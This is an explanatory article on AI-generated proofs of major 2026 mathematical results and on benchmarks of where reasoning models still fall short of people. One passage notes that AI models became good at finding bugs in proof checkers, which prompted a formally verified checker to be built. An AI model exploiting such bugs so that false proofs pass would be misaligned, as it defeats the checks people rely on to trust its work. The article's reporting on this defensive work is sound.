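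The agent labelled E2 was not looking for zeros on the line. It was trying to limit the number of negative eigenvalues of a certain matrix, a large table of numbers built from the zeros. (Eigenvalues are a standard summary of such a table.) That failed, but E2 noticed that the positive eigenvalues were informative. Leaving repeated zeros aside, each zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and each pair also adds at most one. The sum over primes shows that the positive eigenvalues number at least three quarters of the zeros. So if $x$ of 100 zeros are on the line,

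$$x + \frac{100-x}{2} \ge 75$$

and $x$ is at least 50. That already beat the record.

Claude told Sumner that this was probably wrong. It had three other instances of itself review the argument, each assigned a specific flaw to look for and unable to see the others' work. A fourth reviewer repaired the technical approximations. Another agent searched the literature and found no earlier use of the idea, and another re-proved the prime-number step from its statement alone.

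Sumner then asked whether the number could go higher. Choosing better test functions raised one half only to 50.66%, but a fresh agent found a way to adapt a step of Montgomery's. Suppose there are $N$ zeros counted with repetition and $D$ distinct ones, and that a distinct zero occurs $m$ times. Montgomery had shown, assuming the hypothesis, that the squares $m^2$ add up to at most about $\tfrac43 N$. Since $(m-1)^2$ is never negative, $m^2 \ge 2m-1$, and so

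$$\tfrac43 N \;\ge\; \sum m^2 \;\ge\; \sum (2m-1) \;=\; 2N - D$$

which makes $D$ at least two thirds of $N$. The agent proved a matrix version of this step that works even if some zeros are off the line, with $D$ now counting only those on it. Better test functions took the result from two thirds to 67.2%.

After ten rounds of review, Claude judged that more of its own checking would add nothing and asked for a human number theorist. Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman at Anthropic read the manuscript, as did the number theorists Brian Conrey and Daniel Goldston, whose work it builds on.

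The method has little room for improvement. Claude also proved that no argument using only this information about the zeros can show that more than about 68.2% of them are on the line and unrepeated.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but until October 2026 even the best needed a number that grew like $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c$. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that $c$ cannot go below some fixed positive number. Researchers had long used it as an assumption to argue that other problems are hard too.

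Claude refuted it with an algorithm that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps and also counts the solutions. The exponent $o(n)$ grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, as $\sqrt n$ does, so for any constant $c > 0$ the algorithm takes fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps once $n$ is large enough. It may still be slow on problems of practical size. The result also leaves open whether P equals NP, since $2^{o(n)}$ can still be far more than any power of $n$.

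According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and no human input. People then worked with Claude on the presentation, and Lean accepted a formal version. Anthropic's statement on the origin of the result leaves out who picked the problem. The paper is on Hexagon, a preprint server where contributors report how much of a text they understand, and Anthropic reported "some parts".

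A model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result at about the same time. A single success might have been a lucky guess in a huge number of tries, but luck is less likely when two companies' models succeed within weeks of each other, so the theorem had probably come within reach of this generation of models. Once people knew the theorem was true, they could quickly follow with proofs of their own. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

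### Navier–Stokes and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. On September 8, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that such a flow can stop being smooth.

Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted results on related equations that he and Alpöge had obtained with significant help from AI. Fortnow (2026), in *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, notes that the pair built on a program started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that this approach repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower motion amplifies each ripple until it dominates. The close timing led to a dispute about credit. One reader of Fortnow's post argued that people had done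 the hardest part by finding a promising path for AI agents to search.

OpenAI published a Lean proof and a written proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it is not evidence that the written proof is correct.

In October OpenAI released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt each. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the claim that all the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip that contains them. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine, in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one. The proof relies partly on techniques that he and Alexander Dunn pioneered.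 It introduces no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected a proof to need them, and Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He says it derives from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related theorem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Roughly, Stepanov's method bounds the number of points by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if the zero at each point is repeated ten times, there are at most ten points. Mathematicians usually show that a zero is repeated by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

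Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He wrote that he had a plan to combine two very different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the matching situation for the real problem. He had also recognised a version of Stepanov's method in an argument that OpenAI had published. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. His main example is that Claude imitated repeated zeros with a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each standing in for one more repetition. Claude suggested using $\sqrt X$ lifts for the primes up to $X$, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge admits he has little mastery of this part of the subject. Some steps in his timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude that he could not vouch for.

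Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* concluded that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Sumner's failed attempt in August also suggests this, but Alpöge worked months later and possibly with a better model. Nobody has reported giving the same model the same problem without Alpöge's guidance.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean with no written version. As with Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people only have to check the statement it proves. The theorem says that if $\zeta(s)=0$, and $s$ is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of $s$ is ½. This wording was already in Mathlib, the main Lean library, and experts had vetted it. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and the Lean and Mathlib communities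 had certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors, that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that several independently written checkers accepted it. One of these checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner had just built con-leche because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, though he had not seen an agent exploit such a bug unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

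Alpöge also announced a proof of the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland notes that the theorem in the code covers one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, so results that assume the hypothesis for other functions are still conditional.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of a proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

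### Recombination, new ideas or persistence

| Result | Who chose the direction | What the model did | How people know it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta bound, August | Sumner asked for the full hypothesis, and an agent found the bound by accident | All the mathematics | Lean and four mathematicians |
| Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI, on a problem where people were advancing | Produced the proof, though its debt to people is in dispute | Lean |
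| Quasi-Riemann, October | OpenAI, in a release of 377 results | Combined known ideas | Number theorists worked through it |
| 3-SAT algorithm, October | Not stated | Found the core algorithm without human input | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge | Most of the technical work and some key ideas | Lean and several other checkers |

Recombination of published work explains a lot of this. Claude's zeta bound and OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof both combine published ideas, which the models could draw on because they were trained on the work of many authors. But the specialists knew the same ideas, and in the zeta case they had even published the question. Mathematicians also do much of their best work by combining others' work. The Fields medalist Tim Gowers made a similar point about OpenAI's disproof in May of another conjecture, on distances between points. He wrote that the model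 had used difficult mathematics by people, but that no person deserved credit for the solution.

Pooling what people wrote explains the 3-SAT algorithm least well. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the literature mostly treated as true, so a model that only reproduced the prevailing view would have repeated the hypothesis. Written reasoning and checking matter most when a model has to follow an argument to a conclusion that its training text made unlikely, as this refutation required.

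Claude also expected the proof of its own zeta result to fail, because it had learned how hard such problems are, but its reviewers could not find an error. The reviewers were copies of one model and might all have had the same blind spot. They did better than that suggests, probably because each had a particular flaw to look for and could run numerical tests. Lean confirmed the full argument only after the search was over.

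Persistence explains less than it seems to. Chan and colleagues estimated that a researcher does about 500,000 tokens of work a day. By that rough measure, the two zeta sessions come to 62 days of work and the search for the 3-SAT algorithm to 28 days. Many mathematicians have worked far longer on one problem. These totals exclude work on problems the companies' models failed to solve, but a person could do even several times as much.

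Breadth is harder for people to match. Few mathematicians could seriously attempt 23 unrelated approaches, and fewer would, since most of the work would lie outside their field. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge knows much of that work but still found the proof beyond his expertise.

Some steps also look like new ideas. The matrix inequality behind the zeta bound is elementary, but the agents found no earlier use of it this way. The chain of theta lifts may be a much bigger idea, but experts cannot yet judge it. They told Quanta that Alpöge's explanation makes no sense to them, and one said the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

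The results provide little evidence about the effect of scale or of training by reward, because the companies have not published how a smaller model, or one without reward training, performs on the same problems.

### Proofs that nobody can read yet

*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge first put the length of a written version of the proof at more than 250,000 pages. He later said this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which would take more than 16 years to read at ten pages a day.

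In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without understanding why the theorem was true. They hold that a real solution needs both kinds of proof, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is therefore only an answer. They apply the same standard to Alpöge's result in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

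Their argument is a strong account of what mathematicians want. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned that an AI solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well, so the answer has little practical use. The problem was valuable mainly for the methods people would have to invent to solve it.

It would be odd to treat a proof as weaker evidence that a system can out-reason people just because people found it too hard to follow. An unread proof can also be useful. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of theorems assume the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading the Lean code, but they cannot tell how good the reasoning was. Alpöge bets that most of the proof is unnecessary, which would suggest that the system had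 great technical power but chose its route poorly.

The proofs may soon become readable. Experts had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks of its release. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three new results by how far people had "digested" them and put the Riemann proof last, but noted that it at least has a human author whom others can ask. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne explain the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

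### Fields without such checks

These problems had advantages that most questions lack. Other people had stated them precisely, so the models did not have to decide what would count as an answer, a task agents did badly in open-ended research. All the premises had already been published. Agents could also test half-formed ideas in seconds, on known zeros or on functions that break the hypothesis, and a machine could determine whether the finished argument was correct.

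Without that last step, a broad search can do harm, because even careful reviewers will approve a few wrong ideas out of 650. In mathematics, Lean can identify the wrong ones once someone has formalised them. If the ideas were explanations of a disease, all the approved ones would look equally convincing until someone ran the experiments, and in history or economics there may be no experiment to run.

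## Where reasoning models still fall short of people

Much of the best-known evidence against reasoning models comes from tasks far easier than research mathematics, such as moving disks between pegs or ignoring an irrelevant sentence. Most of it dates from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have overcome several of these failures, but people still do better at some kinds of work.

### Puzzles with many moves

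In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model tried every size of puzzle 25 times, and a program checked every move.

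On small puzzles, ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model did as well as or better than the versions that reason at length. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both versions failed on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail at around eight disks, which takes 255. As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed completely, the models wrote less reasoning, though they were mostly far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help.

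*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test was at fault because models could reach their token limit before finishing an answer. The Tower of Hanoi needs $2^n - 1$ moves for $n$ disks, and the reply estimated about ten tokens per move. A list of moves for eight disks would then take only 2,550 tokens, and the limit would matter only from 13 disks. If a model wrote out the whole list again after every move, however, seven disks would already take about 81,000 tokens. Below 13 disks, the objection therefore holds only if the models rewrote the list in this way. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested models on the Tower of Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens. None of their answers was cut off, so the limit was probably not the main problem, although a model might also give up early because it expects the list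 to be too long.

The objection to River Crossing is stronger. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle is solvable only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most $2k - 1$, where $k$ is the number of people the boat holds. Apple's researchers used a boat for three in the larger puzzles, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, yet they counted these as failures by the models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already failed with three pairs and a boat for two. That puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, and the model typically went wrong after about four.

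Compounding errors don't explain this pattern either, since they should not make a model fail after four moves in one puzzle when it can make a hundred correct moves in another. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had probably seen few examples. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty of such puzzles to how local the effect of each move is, how many moves are available and how quickly solutions lengthen as the puzzle grows. The Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves with ten disks, while the checkers puzzle takes only 120 with ten checkers of each colour.

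Apple's researchers measured how well models work through puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi without running code, which people also find hard to do by hand. They compared the models with one another, not with people. A model that can run code can solve the Tower of Hanoi with a program a few lines long. With tools, current models can also do far longer exact work, as Claude did in formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem.

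### Irrelevant and altered details

For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that models' accuracy varied from one version to another. Adding irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of every model tested, in the worst case by more than half. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

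Using irrelevant numbers to solve an arithmetic problem looks like the shortcuts that small models learned in artificial logic problems. Nearly every number matters in school arithmetic, so a model that uses all of them will usually be right. People can make this mistake too, but few would make it often once they had noticed that some numbers were irrelevant.

Models can also react too little to a change, as GPT-5.1 did when it kept conclusions that new information had undercut.

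The best models now do very well on problems unlike any they have seen. The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the researcher François Chollet, test this ability with visual puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 93% and 96% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for the leading models of November 2026.

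ARC-AGI-2 gives only indirect evidence about how irrelevant details affect models, because its puzzles contain no misleading sentences. A narrowly trained model can also solve some of them. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

### Learning a game by playing it

In early 2026, almost anyone could learn an unfamiliar game better than the best models could. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on both finishing and using few actions, so a program that tries everything does badly.

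ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is now the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 records of the two models' play and reasoning, and found that they could often tell what a single action did but still misunderstood how the game worked. They sometimes dropped a correct hypothesis or held on to a wrong one.

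GPT-5.6 Sol did only a little better in July, with 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the test software was partly responsible. It discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so before each move the model had to work out again what it was doing. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead of cutting it off, the score tripled. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup so that comparisons between companies would be fair, according to The Decoder. It has since begun to report both kinds of score. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and the other uses each developer's own way of preserving its reasoning:

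| Model | Month (2026) | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap seems to come mainly from memory. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including none. With only notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the scores with preserved reasoning are a fairer comparison with human performance. The standard, notes-only scores still show a weakness, since a person leaving notes for someone else could probably explain a simple game in a few sentences.

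Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected that even models that had learned to finish the games would need many more actions than people. Astra wrote its notes in a compact notation of its own, with symbols for the objects, their positions and the planned moves.

People remained much cheaper. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, while Astra's best run cost almost $19,000. Many smaller models still can't play the games, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October. But the ability is no longer limited to the largest companies' models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without internet access. The agent tests guesses about the rules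 with a few actions at a time and saves the results, including the guesses it has ruled out, in files it can read later.

### Work that a program cannot grade

Most paid work lacks the fixed rules and definite end that the games have. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. The agent got the client's instructions and files and had to deliver the finished work. Three evaluators then compared it with the freelancer's version and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

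The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the total value, so they were mostly the cheaper ones. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had each reached about 21%. That is a large improvement in 13 months, but the best agent still falls short of the freelancer on more than half of the projects.

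Evaluators in 2025 found that 45.6% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 35.7% had missing parts, 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% had parts that did not match. Some work had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different in each view.

An agent could catch some of these faults by opening its own files and comparing them with the instructions. Mazeika and colleagues blame many of the failures on agents' inability to check and correct their work, especially when this meant looking at images or using something interactive. Poor quality is harder to fix, because a drawing can meet every written requirement and still look like a child made it. For this reason, the researchers gave up the detailed checklists they first tried for grading. We can't tell from a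 single score which faults Claude Fable 5.2 has overcome. File errors should be much easier to train away than poor quality, since a program can detect them.

Not all of these failures come from poor reasoning. An agent may understand what a client wants but be unable to draw it. The agents that wrote research papers in the shadow evaluations are a clearer case of poor reasoning, because they could do all the engineering but misjudged what a good paper needed.

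The index also leaves out tasks that involve talking to the client or working with a team. People who do such tasks can ask what an unclear instruction means, and an agent that scores well on the index might be bad at knowing when to ask.

### Forecasting

Forecasters have to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, and nobody can check their answers until later. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero would be a draw:

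| Season | Bots' average lead per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, because scores vary so much between questions that the test could miss a modest difference. The gap in spring 2025 was much larger and statistically significant, so the bots have improved.

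Some individuals may still be better than any bot. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Adding more bots to a team also didn't always help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, far more than a team of the ten best bots did. The weaker bots probably share many of their errors.

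Other comparisons also suggest the gap has nearly closed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, a year after writing that they could not compete with them. He cites a July announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI agents are statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on its own test, ForecastBench. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots.

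### Contaminated tests and human baselines

Forecasting questions have an advantage as a test because nobody knows the answers when forecasters make their predictions. Many other tests are contaminated, meaning the questions or answers were in the model's training text. Shojaee and colleagues found a hint of this in the AIME mathematics competition. Human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests the 2025 problems were slightly easier. The models did worse in 2025, most likely because some had seen the 2024 problems.

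Contamination makes models look better than they are, but it can also make their reasoning look more fragile than it is. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem and has memorised the answers to half of an old test. It will score 80% on that test, since it gets the memorised half right and 60% of the rest. On a new version with different numbers, it will score 60%. The first score overstates the model's ability, but the drop doesn't mean that changing the numbers disrupted its reasoning, because it could solve 60% of such problems all along.

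Test makers try to avoid contamination by keeping questions private, as Mazeika and colleagues do with 230 of their 240 projects. For First Proof's *Third Batch*, mathematicians submitted research problems they had solved but not published. Five AI systems each got one attempt at ten of these problems, and about 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. This kind of test is expensive, and its makers can use each problem only once, because publishing the solution would put it into later training text.

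The choice of human baseline matters at least as much. ARC-AGI-3 originally compared models with the second-best person on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, because when hundreds of people play a game without instructions, somebody usually happens to try the right thing first. A typical person would have scored well below 100% against that standard, so a model could have matched most people and still looked inferior. ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to more typical play.

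The new baseline has its own bias because it leaves out people who did not finish a level. It also describes members of the public on their first attempt, so a model that beats it may not beat someone who is good at puzzles.

The Remote Labor Index sets a much higher standard. Each project comes with work by a freelancer who specialised in that field. These freelancers had done 89 earlier jobs on average, and they chose which past work to offer the researchers. The human score is therefore perfect by definition, although a second freelancer with the same instructions might well have done worse. No single person could do all the projects, which cover 23 kinds of work. A score of 41.3% on this index may represent more ability than a far higher score against ordinary people, and neither score alone shows how close a model is to "human level".

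### A missing ingredient or a shrinking list

Some researchers think that failures like these have a common cause that more training of the same kind won't remove. Yann LeCun has long argued that a system trained on text lacks the model of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that neural networks need built-in machinery for manipulating symbols. Chollet emphasises the ability to learn new skills efficiently, as distinct from already having many. Others think the failures are separate weaknesses that developers are removing one at a time.

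Chollet's argument was partly right. Base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training text, whereas reasoning models now almost solve it. So base models did lack something important, but developers supplied it by training them to reason at length before answering, without replacing language models with a different kind of system.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to reconcile with the idea that models still lack an important ingredient. When the test came out, Chollet saw only two possible positions, according to The Decoder. Either general AI is possible and will eventually solve these games, as ordinary people can, or AI is an automation tool that will always need human help with each new task. Models' scores rose from below 1% to almost 100% in about six months. OpenAI has not published what it changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, so it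 may have added a new ingredient. But Frieder attributes the strong results of a much smaller system to many separate improvements, none of them decisive, as one would expect if models had many separate weaknesses rather than one missing ingredient.

The games also bear on Marcus's argument, because Astra invented a notation for each game and reasoned with it, which is symbol manipulation by any ordinary definition. It solved nearly all the games without being able to run code. In a version of the test where it could run code, it wrote its own programs for finding paths and planning moves. A supporter of Marcus could argue that the computer running those programs is the symbolic machinery he said was needed, but Astra did not depend on it. The games provide little evidence about LeCun's argument, because they take place on a small grid where nothing is heavy, slippery or out of sight.

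ARC Prize does not regard Astra as generally intelligent. It said at the launch that solving the games would not prove general intelligence, and it notes that their rules and goals are much simpler than those of the real world. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just applications of known ones. Some steps in recent AI proofs already look like new ideas, so it may be hard to agree on what counts as one.

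Someone who expects the list to keep shrinking can predict that ordinary improvements will solve the new test within about a year, as they did the last one. If scores stayed near zero while the same models improved at everything else, that would be good evidence that the models lack something ordinary improvements don't supply. A quick success would be less conclusive, since developers might have trained their models on thousands of similar tasks. To rule this out, the organisers would need tasks that people can do and that no developer has thought to train models on.
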